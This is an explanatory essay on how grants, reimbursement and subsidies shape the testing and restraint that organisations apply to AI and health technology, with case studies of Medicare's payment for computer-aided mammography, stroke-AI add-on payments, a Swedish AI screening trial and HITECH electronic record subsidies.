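# How funding for innovation shapes which AI safety practices organisations adopt

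## How funding enters a decision about safety

Funding for innovation is money that governments, insurers, foundations and investors pay to get new technology developed or into use. When the technology is an AI system, the terms of the funding can affect how carefully an organisation tests the system and whether it holds the system back if it tests badly. A hospital choosing software to read scans takes into account its own view of the risk, its budget and what others will pay for. So do schools, charities, government departments and companies that build AI models.

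The money comes through four channels. A grant is a sum from a government or foundation for a stated project, usually awarded after a competition. In public purchasing, a government agency buys a product for its own use, under a contract that can require tests or set the terms of use. Reimbursement is what an insurer or public health programme pays each time a provider uses an approved product or procedure, as Medicare did for computer-read mammograms. Investors supply capital in return for a share of a company or its profits, and may attach terms about how the company governs itself. A *funding condition* is anything an organisation must do or promise to receive the money. The channels also differ in timing. A grant-maker often judges a plan before anyone has built the product, whereas an insurer that pays per use maintains the incentive for as long as the product stays in service.

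A *safety practice* is something an organisation does to prevent or catch harm from an AI system. Pre-deployment testing means checking the system against stated requirements before users depend on it. In an independent evaluation, people who do not profit from the result design the test and report the findings. Monitoring after launch picks up failures that the tests missed. Human fallback means keeping trained people who can take over when the system fails or does not suit the user. Usage limits restrict who may use the system and for what. Any of these practices may lead to *restraint*, which means delaying, limiting, stopping or declining a deployment because nobody has shown that it is safe or does any good. Restraint is awkward to fund because it does not produce a product.

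### Why organisations test too little

An evaluation costs money now and produces knowledge that mostly benefits other people. *When Will We Ever Learn* (Savedoff, Levine and Birdsall, 2006), a report by a Center for Global Development working group, made this argument about social programmes in developing countries. Whoever commissions a study pays for it, and any other agency can then use the results for free. Economists call such knowledge a public good and expect organisations acting alone to produce too little of it. Some evaluations happen anyway because the commissioning body learns about its own programme.

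Timing also discourages sound evaluation, which has to begin when the programme does, while managers are busy getting it running, and brings benefits only years later. An agency that depends on the goodwill of donors or taxpayers also risks paying for evidence that weakens its next appeal for funds. Savedoff and colleagues note that organisations sometimes press researchers to soften or bury bad findings. Many of the completed studies are weak. Of 127 studies of community health-financing schemes that the International Labour Organization reviewed in 2002, only two supported firm conclusions about access to care.

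Most of this applies to AI. A hospital that runs a careful trial of a diagnostic tool bears the cost, and every other hospital thinking of buying the tool gets the result. The result may transfer less well, because a tool can perform differently on another hospital's patients and scanners. That weakens the public-good argument a little, but it also means more hospitals need to run their own tests.

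Budgets can make evaluation compete with services for the same money. England's mayoral combined authorities, which run services such as regional transport, have few dedicated funds for evaluation, so they pay for it from the budget for delivering services, according to What Works Growth's *Evaluation for the common good*.

Safety practices are also usually harder to sell than the products they apply to. Everett Rogers's textbook on how new ideas and products spread, *Diffusion of Innovations* (1983), describes "preventive innovations", such as insurance and seat belts, which people adopt to avoid a bad event that may never happen. These spread especially slowly because nobody can point to the benefit; American seat-belt use had stalled at 20 to 25 per cent when Rogers wrote. A safety test for a chatbot is a preventive innovation, while the chatbot itself usually isn't.

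### Pro-innovation bias

Rogers calls the opposite tendency *pro-innovation bias*, the rarely stated assumption that everyone in a group should adopt an innovation soon, and that nobody should alter or reject it. He was criticising fellow researchers. The bias arose partly because organisations that promoted innovations paid for much of the research, and researchers tended to take on their sponsors' outlook. Successful products were also easier to study, because they had adopters to interview, while rejected ones left little evidence. In addition, a founding study in the field concerned hybrid corn in Iowa, which, unlike most innovations, was profitable for every farmer in the sample. As a result, researchers learned much more about adoption than about rejection.

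Funders of AI may share the bias, though this is a further inference. It is easier to make about a funder whose stated purpose is to spread a technology. If the funder's annual report counts systems installed, a hospital that tested a system and sensibly declined it is either left out or listed as a failure.

Drawing mainly on family-planning programmes that paid people to adopt contraception, Rogers concluded that incentives raise the number of adopters but may lower the quality of their decisions. Someone who adopted partly for the payment has less reason to continue afterwards. Rogers also describes *overadoption*, where people adopt something that experts think they should have refused. The main example is the CAT scanner, a computerised X-ray machine costing over half a million dollars. American hospitals and clinics had 6 of them in 1973 and 1,471 by 1980. Congress's Office of Technology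 Assessment concluded that they had spread without detailed proof of safety or efficacy. Buyers could recover a good part of the cost through federal reimbursement of patients' fees.

This evidence is only suggestive, because prestige was another motive and Rogers offers no comparison with hospitals that could not claim the money. A 1981 conference found that some big-city hospitals still had no scanner, so the market seems not to have been saturated. Scanners have since become ordinary hospital equipment, so the early buyers were right about the technology, though they bought it before the evidence supported it.

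### The value of waiting

Delaying a product can be worthwhile when it is uncertain whether the product works, though delay is pure loss to anyone confident that it does. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out what economists now call *quasi-option value*, the gain from putting off an irreversible decision until more information arrives. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its manual on cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest. A government that clears the land now gets a fairly predictable income from farming, but cannot restore the forest if the trees later prove valuable. If it waits, it can choose once it knows more. Waiting has this value only when there is uncertainty, the decision is irreversible and there is a real chance of learning more. The value may still be small. In a study of Costa Rican forests cited by the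 OECD, it mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

An organisation may be unable to reverse its adoption of AI even if it can switch the software off. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) gives the example of secondary schools, which might be unable to roll back the use of language models even after it became clear that they harmed learning. An employer that has dismissed the staff who used to do the work is in a similar position. Human fallback keeps the decision reversible, which is one reason to count it as a safety practice.

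Acemoglu and Lensman, economists at MIT, model a society that learns over time whether a powerful new technology will prove disastrous. In their model, the best course is to adopt the technology gradually and speed up only once a disaster looks unlikely, but firms that bear only part of the damage adopt it too fast. The share of the damage that falls on the organisation making the decision also matters a great deal when a funder is involved.

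### A worked example

A hypothetical clinic is considering a chatbot to advise patients. The chatbot has a 60 per cent chance of working, which would bring a benefit of 100, and a 40 per cent chance of giving bad advice, which would cause harm of 150. Deploying it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 150 = 0. A fully reliable test costs 10, and the delay cuts the benefit to 90. If the chatbot fails the test, the clinic drops it and avoids the harm. Testing first therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 90 − 10 = 44.

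Now a funder offers a grant of 50 for deployment this year. Testing first would take too long for the clinic to qualify, so it compares 50 for deploying now with 44 for testing first, and deploys now. The grant only moves money from the funder to the clinic, so the total value of the clinic's choice to everyone falls from 44 to zero.

The example so far assumes that the clinic bears all of the harm, but in practice patients would bear much of it. If the clinic bears a third, deploying now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 50 = 40 to it, while testing first is still worth 44, so any grant above 4 is enough to reverse the choice.

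| Share of harm the clinic bears | Deploy now | Test first | Grant that reverses the choice, if only for deployment this year | Grant that reverses it, with no deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 44 | above 44 | above 110 |
| One third | 40 | 44 | above 4 | above 10 |
| One fifth | 48 | 44 | none needed | none needed |

A grant paid on deployment discourages testing even without a deadline. The clinic can test first and still collect the grant if the chatbot passes, but it loses the grant if the chatbot fails, which happens 40 per cent of the time. For the clinic that bears a third of the harm, removing the deadline raises the tipping point only from 4 to 10.

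A grant for a completed test, whatever its result, does the opposite. A payment of 10 raises the value of testing first to 54 and leaves the value of deploying now at 40. It matters that the grant doesn't depend on the result, because a funder that paid only for a pass would give the clinic a reason to pick an easy test.

Real tests also miss some harmful chatbots. Suppose this one missed a quarter of them. Testing first would still be worth 29 to everyone together, compared with 0 for deploying now. But for the clinic, which bears a third of the harm, testing first would be worth 39 and deploying now 40, so it would skip the test even if no grant were on offer.

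### The case for paying for adoption

Testing first is the better choice in the example above because a 40 per cent chance of serious harm is high. If the chance were 10 per cent, deploying now would be worth 75 and testing first 71. A grant that hurried the clinic would then do no damage, and might help if the clinic were dithering. Delay also harms patients if the tool finds cancers that doctors miss. Each further month of testing then leads to deaths the tool could have prevented, and those patients are harder to identify than the ones a bad tool injures.

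The example also does not compare the chatbot with the care patients would otherwise get. In many places the established service is poor, has a long waiting list, or does not exist. A tool that makes mistakes may still be better than no radiologist, so its harm should be measured as the extra harm compared with that alternative. Rogers quotes J. D. Eveland, who even called encouraging good innovations "virtually a public duty".

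The strongest argument is that early users discover things that later users learn for free, so there is a public-good case for paying early users as well as evaluators. Gans (2024) shows in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on where the learning happens. Waiting makes sense if laboratories can find the harm and adoption is hard to undo. But if the harm shows up only in real use and the organisation can still withdraw, learning favours faster adoption, even for a moderately pessimistic planner. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) had already pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Fisher's original work with Arrow assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone went ahead.

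Suppose that no test can detect the harm from the clinic's chatbot in advance, but a year of use will reveal it. The first year is worth 0 on average, as before. In the second year, the clinic keeps a good chatbot, which is worth another 100, and withdraws a bad one, so that year is worth 60 on average. If the clinic cannot withdraw a bad chatbot, the second year is also worth 0 on average. The clinic must also monitor the chatbot to gain the 60, because without monitoring it learns nothing from the harm that patients suffer in the first year. A subsidy for early use is much easier to defend when it also pays for monitoring.

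A limited pilot is a middle course between full deployment and waiting. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, compares the three options and shows that a pilot is better than waiting if and only if the capability it builds is worth more than the pilot costs. Rapid technical progress can also be a reason to postpone full deployment, because a system installed today may capture only part of later improvements. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the model includes the adopting firm's returns but not harm to anyone else. This commercial case for pilots is useful, but it does not settle how many patients a pilot should include.

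### What would have happened without the money?

Organisations that took money for technology and then tested too little are easy to find, but to blame the money, one has to know what they would have done without it. Savedoff and colleagues apply this standard to social programmes, and two of their examples show how badly a study without a proper comparison group can mislead. Families in an American programme of social-service visits became better off, but so did families researchers randomly assigned to receive no visits. In Kenya, retrospective studies of schools suggested that audiovisual aids raised test scores, but randomised studies then found little or no effect.

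The clinic that bears a fifth of the harm deploys its chatbot untested with or without a grant. An observer who saw the chatbot go live a month after the grant arrived would probably blame the funder by mistake.

Funders seldom assign payment rules at random, so researchers need other ways to judge whether a payment changed a decision. The best substitute is to compare funded organisations with similar ones that could not get the money. Failing that, researchers can look at the same organisations before a payment began or after it ended, or at records from the time showing why managers decided as they did. Each method has weaknesses, because prices fall and products improve while a subsidy is running, staff shortages push organisations towards automation anyway, and funders tend to choose applicants who already meant to go ahead. Refusals are the hardest to count because, as Rogers explained,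 an organisation that considered a system or a grant and declined it usually leaves nothing to study.

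## Medicare's payments for computer-read mammograms

In 2001 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, began paying extra when a radiologist used software to help read a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. Radiologists used such software on fewer than 5 per cent of screening mammograms that year, but on 74 per cent of those covered by Medicare by 2008. Researchers who later compared hundreds of thousands of mammograms found no sign that it helped radiologists catch more cancers. The payment's known start and end dates help in judging its effect, but Medicare offered it everywhere at once, so there is no unpaid group for comparison.

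### What the software did

Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks places on a mammogram that might be cancer. The first system approved in the United States was ImageChecker, made by the Californian company R2 Technology and listed at $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). A laser scanner digitised the film, and a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, picked out possible tumours and specks of calcium. The radiologist first read the film unaided, then looked at the computer's marks on a screen and checked them against the film. The radiologist still decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

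The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved ImageChecker in mid-1998. In the supporting studies, the share of cancers that radiologists detected rose from about 80 per cent to almost 88 per cent, according to Oncology News International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System*. The FDA's outside advisers backed the device unanimously. The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* reported that an FDA medical officer at their meeting estimated the device could pick out 31 to 44 per cent more potentially positive mammograms for review. Edward Sickles, chief of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, told Diagnostic Imaging that the system was "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

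These early studies mostly measured whether the software could mark cancers on selected mammograms in a laboratory. Routine screening is different because cancer is rare. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, worked through the most optimistic case. Unaided radiologists find 4 or 5 cancers per 1,000 women screened. If CAD raised that by a fifth, it would add one cancer per 1,000 women, and radiologists would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks to find it. A radiologist who trusts the marks too readily will call back many healthy women, while one who gets used to dismissing them may dismiss a mark on a real cancer.

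### How Congress came to pay for it

In a spending law passed at the end of 2000, Congress added $15 for technology that converts film to a digital image and then analyses it "with software to identify possible problem areas", as quoted in AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. The new rates applied from April 2001, according to *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), a memorandum from HCFA, the agency that then ran Medicare. In 2002 Medicare moved the payment into its regular fee schedule and gave it its own billing code, which is probably why many accounts date it from that year.

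Health Imaging's *AIM*, a report on a 2010 article by Joshua Fenton, a physician at the University of California, Davis, lists the reasons his team gave for Congress's decision. Manufacturers saw Medicare coverage as critical to early sales and lobbied for it. Members of Congress knew that women ranked breast cancer among their main health worries, and may have feared seeming to deny them an advance. Congress also had no body of its own to assess the evidence, because in 1995 it had closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had criticised the spread of unproven CAT scanners. Medicare's officials can refuse to cover a screening test, as they later did with virtual colonoscopy, but Congress had already decided that Medicare would cover computer-read mammograms.

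Medicare's billing code required only computer analysis and a further review by a physician. The fee therefore paid for a human check, but a clinic earned the same amount whether or not it monitored how the software affected its rates of false alarms and biopsies. The fee was originally $15 and had reached $19.13 by 2003. At $15, a clinic needed about 12,000 payments to recover ImageChecker's list price, before running costs. This favoured busy clinics and gave any clinic that had bought the machine a reason to use it on every patient.

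### How much of the spread was due to payment

Fenton's team estimated that, among Medicare patients aged 68 to 89, radiologists used CAD on 4.8 per cent of screening mammograms in 2001 and 26.9 per cent in 2003. Claims data in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?* (2010) show that Medicare paid for about 5.7 million screening mammograms in 2004 and 5.8 million in 2008, while the number read with CAD rose from 2.3 million to 4.3 million. By 2012, 83 per cent of screening mammograms in the clinics that Lehman and colleagues tracked were digital and read with CAD.

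The timing suggests that payment mattered. ImageChecker had been on sale for nearly three years before the fee began, with little effect on ordinary practice, and use then rose more than fivefold in two years. But new products often spread slowly at first and then quickly, even without a subsidy. A competing system, Second Look, also entered the market after the FDA approved it in January 2002 (*Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data*, 2002).

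Digital mammography is a bigger complication. A clinic with digital equipment does not need to scan film before running CAD, so the software became easier to use as clinics replaced their old machines. Medicare also encouraged that change by paying more for digital images. Under the 2000 law, it paid about $122 for a digital diagnostic mammogram and $81 for one on film. Some of the growth in CAD may therefore be an indirect effect of the higher payment for digital mammograms rather than of the payment for CAD.

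Radiologists disagreed about the role of money. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) reported that some doubted business concerns would much affect the choice to use CAD. Fenton described the fee as compensation for the extra work of looking at the film again. Radiologists also had a good medical reason to want CAD, because everyone who reads mammograms misses some cancers.

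According to the claims data, private offices used CAD on 81 per cent of screening mammograms in 2008 and hospitals on 70 per cent. This is weak evidence that money mattered, because radiologists who own an office probably benefit more directly from the fee than those a hospital employs. The gap is modest, though, and hospitals may buy equipment more slowly. Payment probably explains a good part of the speed of adoption, because few clinics would have bought such an expensive machine without a way to recover the cost, but the evidence does not support a percentage estimate.

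### Whether the software helped patients

In 2007, Fenton's team published the first large study of CAD in ordinary practice, and AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* described its reception. The study covered 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the facilities installed CAD during those years, so the researchers could compare their results before and after installation, and with those of the 36 facilities that never installed it. They used two standard measures: *sensitivity*, the share of cancers that the reading catches, and *specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom it correctly clears.

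After the seven facilities installed CAD, specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 per cent, or 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without breast cancer. Biopsies rose by a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4 to 84.0 per cent, but chance could easily account for that, since only 156 women in the CAD group had cancer. The detection rate hardly changed, from 4.15 to 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms. Fenton's team calculated that a proper test of sensitivity would need about 750,000 mammograms. The seven facilities had started with unusually few false alarms, so some rise towards the average was likely, but their false alarm rate rose well past the average and ended up higher than at the facilities without CAD.

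A larger follow-up in 2011, covering 1.6 million mammograms from 90 centres, found much less harm. At the 25 centres that had adopted CAD, specificity fell only from 91.9 to 91.4 per cent and sensitivity did not change, according to NEJM Clinician. The results may differ because radiologists had learned to discount the false marks, or because the seven early adopters in the earlier study were unusual.

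Fenton's 2013 study of about 160,000 women on Medicare gave some support to the software's defenders. CAD was associated with more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. It was also associated with more follow-up tests and, as Health Imaging reported, with finding breast cancers at an earlier stage, which is the purpose of screening. But many cases of DCIS would never have harmed the patient, particularly an older one, and treating those cases does harm without any benefit.

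Lehman and colleagues then compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD and 129,807 read without it, from 2003 to 2009. The 271 radiologists worked at 66 facilities, and 107 of them had read mammograms both ways, so the researchers could compare the same radiologist's readings with and without CAD.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
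| Sensitivity, all readings | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity, all readings | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Sensitivity, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |
| Specificity, the 107 radiologists who read both ways | 90.7% | 89.6% |

The differences across all readings are small enough to be due to chance. If the statistical adjustments were adequate, however, the results rule out a large benefit. At the favourable end of the margin of error, CAD would have raised sensitivity by about one percentage point, compared with the eight suggested by the studies behind its approval. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the result, so inexperience does not explain it.

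The drop among the 107 radiologists is more alarming but less certain. Lehman suggested, in a statement from the Group Health Research Institute, that radiologists may depend too much on the software and ignore suspicious areas it leaves unmarked. But the paper urges caution about this subgroup. Half of the 107 used CAD for at least 93 per cent of their readings. Some worked at one site with the software and another without, so the patients and equipment could also have differed.

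None of these studies randomly assigned women to CAD. Radiologists may have used it more on difficult cases, which would make it look worse than it was. In Lehman's data, 83 per cent of the women in the CAD group were non-Hispanic white, compared with 49 per cent in the other group. The researchers adjusted for this and for age, but they could not adjust for unrecorded differences.

Sensitivity can also understate how many more cancers CAD finds, because these studies counted a cancer as missed only if it came to light within a year or so. Suppose 10 cancers would come to light within a year anyway, and an unaided radiologist catches 8, for a sensitivity of 80 per cent. With CAD, the radiologist catches the same 8 plus 2 slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden beyond that year. Sensitivity is now 10 out of 12, or 83 per cent, a small rise even though the radiologist has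 found a quarter more cancers. This is a fair objection to comparing sensitivity alone, but in Lehman's study the number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms was also the same in both groups.

CAD did better in a British randomised trial that tested whether it could replace a second reader. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) covered 31,057 women in a screening programme where two people normally read each mammogram. One reader with CAD caught about as many cancers as two readers without it, though with slightly more false alarms. CAD might therefore have saved labour in Britain. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so Medicare was paying to add CAD to that reading.

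### The end of the separate payment

By 2015 Medicare was paying about $7 for each use of computer-aided detection (CAD), and many private insurers were paying over $20. Lehman and colleagues estimated the national cost at more than $400 million a year and questioned continuing to charge for CAD. Fenton's accompanying commentary, *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, asked Congress to end coverage and to withhold broad spending on new medical technology until large studies had shown its benefit in practice.

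That last demand is hard to meet, because if a proper study needs 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with the software, many clinics must use the software before anyone knows whether it works. Gans's argument favours some early adoption in such cases, because early use produces the evidence. Medicare could have paid for CAD in a few regions first and compared them with the rest, which would have given it an answer years sooner and for much less money.

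The separate payment for CAD ended on 1 January 2017 because the billing codes changed. New codes covered a mammogram together with CAD "when performed", and the separate CAD codes disappeared, as EmblemHealth (2016), a New York insurer, told its doctors. Medicare applied the new rule through its own older codes during 2017 and adopted the new ones in January 2018, according to RACmonitor's *Radiology question for the week of January 23 2017* (2017). That may be why some accounts give 2018 as the year Medicare stopped paying. Under the new rule, Medicare paid a clinic the same amount whether or not it used CAD, but did not declare the software ineffective or forbid its use.

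Medicare's claims stopped recording CAD use after 2017 because the new codes are the same whether or not the radiologist used the software. Researchers therefore can't use the claims to tell whether use fell, which would have been good evidence that the fee had sustained it. Continued use would have been hard to interpret, because a clinic that already owns the software pays little to keep running it. The fee could have caused the original purchase even if removing it had no effect on use.

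In 2022, Joann Elmore and Christoph Lee, two physicians who study breast screening, drew the lesson that, for newer AI, Medicare should pay for "improved patient outcomes, not just improved technical performance in artificial settings" (quoted in UCLA Health's *Jonsson Comprehensive Cancer Center researcher urges caution*).

### The add-on payment for stroke software

Medicare already had a stricter way to pay for new products. The 2000 law that introduced the CAD fee also created the new technology add-on payment for patients admitted to hospital. Medicare normally pays a hospital a fixed sum for each stay, based largely on the diagnosis, so a hospital that buys a costly new tool gets no more money for using it, at least until Medicare recalculates its rates. Until then, the add-on covers part of the extra cost.

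A product must pass three tests to qualify. It must be new, which usually means that it has been on the market for no more than two or three years and is not substantially similar to an older product. It must be expensive enough that the ordinary payment is inadequate for patients who receive it. It must also be a substantial clinical improvement on existing care. Medicare has since added another route that exempts devices the FDA designates as breakthroughs from the clinical-improvement test.

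In 2020 Viz.ai's stroke software became the first radiology AI product to qualify for the add-on. It checks CT scans of the brain's blood vessels for a blockage in a large artery and alerts the hospital's stroke specialists. Radiologists still read every scan as usual. Ridley reported in *Will Medicare reimbursement propel radiology AI market?* that the application took two years and several clinical studies. Viz.ai's chief executive, Chris Mansi, told Ridley that the studies showed the software saved time, improved outcomes and widened access to care.

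The case rested largely on speed. That is better evidence than a count of correct marks on selected images, because brain tissue dies while an artery stays blocked and faster treatment generally leaves patients less disabled. But it does not show that patients recovered better because a hospital had the software. Some of the company's figures are also doubtful. Mansi said that the software saved an average of 66 minutes per patient and that each minute of delay cost an insurer $1,059. Together, those figures imply that an insurer would save almost $70,000 per patient, which is hard to believe.

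The payment was 65 per cent of the hospital's estimated loss on a patient, up to $1,040. If a stay cost $800 more than Medicare's ordinary payment, the hospital got $520, and if the ordinary payment covered the stay, it got nothing. Viz.ai expected about half of the Medicare patients whose scans it analysed for a suspected stroke to qualify. The payment was available for three years from the start of the 2021 fiscal year, whereas the CAD fee had no expiry date.

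Michael Cannavo, an imaging consultant, nevertheless told Ridley that the add-on was "a way for hospitals to make money, plain and simple". On paper, the hospital always bears at least 35 per cent of the loss, but there was no annual limit on what one hospital could collect. If a hospital pays a flat yearly fee for the software, each further patient costs it almost nothing, so a busy stroke centre could collect more than it spent. Another weakness, which the CAD fee shares, is that the maker has to produce evidence only once, for the whole country, and the hospital gets nothing extra for checking how the software performs on its own patients.

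### A randomised trial of newer software

CAD's poor record is weak evidence about whether modern AI can read mammograms. Today's systems learn from far larger collections of images and can score a whole examination for risk, which lets a clinic use them to decide how many people should read it. But better laboratory results are not enough. Lehman warned in RSNA's *Responsible Steps to Implementing AI in Breast Screening* that results from collections of mammograms with extra cancers added are unlikely to carry over directly to ordinary clinics. CAD failed because its laboratory results did not carry over.

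Sweden's MASAI trial avoided that problem by testing AI within the national screening programme. Between 2021 and 2022, researchers led by Kristina Lång of Lund University randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, aided by the software's marks. Swedish public funds and a cancer charity paid for the trial.

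Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The false-alarm rates were similar, at 1.5 per cent with AI and 1.4 per cent without. Finding more cancers does not prove that women benefit, because some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between screenings and include the dangerous cancers that screening missed.

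Those results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI was not worse, and it did. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. This is much stronger evidence than anyone had for CAD when Congress agreed to pay for it, and it supports using this kind of AI in programmes like Sweden's.

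An American insurer would still have questions, because the trial took place in one country with one company's software and did not measure deaths. It also compared AI with two radiologists, whereas an American clinic would usually add it to one. The result is more impressive for that, since two readers are harder to match. But Swedish radiologists call back only about 2 per cent of women for more tests, and the Americans in Lehman's study called back about 9 per cent, so American radiologists might respond to the same software quite differently.

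## Subsidies and certification tests for electronic health records

The HITECH Act, part of the economic stimulus law Congress passed in February 2009, paid American hospitals and doctors to replace paper charts with electronic health records, software that stores patients' histories and lets doctors order drugs and tests. The payments eventually came to more than $35 billion. HITECH paid only those who used certified software in specified ways, whereas Medicare's mammography fee had required very little of the clinics that collected it. Some of the required uses were safety practices, such as automatic checks for dangerous drug combinations.

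### From certification to payment

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, listed the functions a record system needed. Private certification bodies tested each product against the list, following scripts ONC published in advance. A hospital or doctor then had to show "meaningful use" of a certified product. From 2011 this included entering drug orders on the computer for more than 30 per cent of patients on medication, keeping checks for drug interactions and allergies switched on, and setting up at least one further rule to guide care.

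Medicare paid doctors and hospitals mostly on the basis of figures they reported themselves on a government website. The health department's inspector general later examined 100 doctors whom Medicare had paid between 2011 and 2014, and found that 14 had not met the requirements. The inspector general estimated from this sample that $729 million of the $6.1 billion paid to doctors in that period was improper.

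A doctor could collect up to $44,000 over five years from Medicare, or $63,750 over six from Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. Medicare's formula for a hospital started with $2 million, added $200 for each patient discharged between the 1,150th and the 23,000th in a year, and multiplied the total by Medicare's share of the hospital's patients. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a Medicare share of 40 per cent would have received about $1.5 million in the first year. The payment then fell by a quarter of that sum each year, so the hospital would have received about $3.8 million over four years.

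From 2015, Medicare cut its payments to doctors and hospitals that still did not comply. The cut for doctors was 1 per cent of their Medicare fees that year and rose to 3 per cent by 2017. Hospitals lost a quarter of their annual payment increase at first, then half, then three quarters.

### How much adoption the money caused

About 9 per cent of general hospitals had at least a basic electronic record in 2008, and 84 per cent did by 2015. Some of that increase would have happened without HITECH's subsidies, because computers were getting cheaper and better. But the subsidies excluded psychiatric, rehabilitation and long-term hospitals, which gave researchers a comparison group that they lacked for the mammography fee.

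*HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, 2017) compares hospitals that were eligible for the payments with hospitals that were not. It measures how fast adoption grew each year in both groups, before and after the payments began.

| Yearly growth in adoption (percentage points) | Before payments | After payments began | Change |
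|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 | 14.2 | 11.0 |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |

The study estimates HITECH's effect as the difference between the two changes, which is 7.9 points a year before rounding. This is good evidence that the money mattered, but weaker evidence of how much, because psychiatric hospitals need different software from general ones and adoption was already growing faster in the eligible group. The study also cannot separate the effect of the bonuses from the effect of the threat of later cuts.

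David Dranove and colleagues found a smaller effect in *Investment Subsidies and the Adoption of Electronic Medical Records in Hospitals* (2015). Adoption among independent hospitals rose from 48 per cent in 2008 to 77 per cent in 2011. They estimated that without HITECH it would have reached 67 per cent by 2011 and 77 per cent by 2013. Because the government also paid hospitals that would have bought the software anyway, each extra adoption cost about $48 million. Their data end in the first year of payments, so they probably miss part of the effect. Both studies found that the subsidy increased adoption, but they differ on whether it changed how many hospitals eventually adopted or mainly led them to adopt sooner.

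### What happened to safety

The best long-run evidence comes from a voluntary test run by the Leapfrog Group, an organisation of large employers that buy health insurance. Hospital staff enter orders for made-up patients into their own working system and record whether it warns them. The orders are modelled on real ones that injured or killed people.

Classen, Holmgren and colleagues analysed ten years of results from more than 2,000 hospitals in *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems From 2009 to 2018* (2020). Basic checks cover problems such as allergies and interactions between two drugs. Advanced checks need more of the patient's record, such as a laboratory result showing that the kidneys are failing.

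| Dangerous orders caught | 2009 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 53.9% | 65.6% |
| Basic checks | 69.8% | 85.6% |
| Advanced checks | 29.6% | 46.1% |

After nearly a decade and tens of billions of dollars, the average system still let through about a third of the test orders. HITECH may have contributed to the improvement, but these figures can't establish that because the study had no unsubsidised group and the hospitals taking the test changed from year to year. Meaningful use required interaction and allergy checks, which are basic, yet advanced checks improved by as many points.

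A warning also does no good if the doctor ignores it. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of drug safety alerts. A hospital could still satisfy the meaningful-use rule by leaving the alerts on.

Evidence on patients' survival is mixed, and some of the most alarming evidence predates the subsidy. Yong Han and colleagues (2005) found that mortality among children transferred to a Pittsburgh children's hospital for specialist care rose from 2.8 to 6.6 per cent after the hospital introduced computerised ordering. Staff could no longer order drugs before a critically ill child arrived, and ordering took longer. Christopher Longhurst and colleagues (2010) found that mortality fell by a fifth after a children's hospital at Stanford introduced computerised ordering. Each study compared one hospital with its own past, so other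 changes could have contributed to either result. Still, the contrast suggests that how a hospital installs the software matters a great deal.

Larger studies are more reassuring. Michael Barnett and colleagues (2016) compared 17 hospitals that switched to a new record system with 399 others nearby, and found no overall rise in deaths, readmissions or safety incidents among Medicare patients. Sunny Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018) followed hospitals from 2008 to 2013. Hospitals with more electronic functions at the start had slightly higher death rates, but the gap closed as the systems matured. Death rates also fell as hospitals added functions, though those hospitals may have been improving in other ways too. On balance, electronic records probably help patients after a risky period of adjustment. The HITECH timetable pushed thousands of hospitals into that period at about the same time.

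Medicare eventually attached a broader safety practice to the money. From 2022 it asked hospitals each year whether they had assessed their record systems against a set of federal safety guides. At first hospitals could answer no without penalty. From 2024 they had to answer yes, but they still did not have to fix any problems they found.

### Software built to pass the test

In May 2017 eClinicalWorks, three of its founders and several employees agreed to pay $155 million to settle a federal lawsuit. The company was one of the largest sellers of record systems to doctors' offices, and the Justice Department alleged that it had cheated on certification. Certified software had to be able to retrieve the standard code for any drug, so that a pharmacy's computer would read a prescription correctly. The published test used 16 codes. According to the government, eClinicalWorks typed those 16 into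 its program instead of connecting it to the full database.

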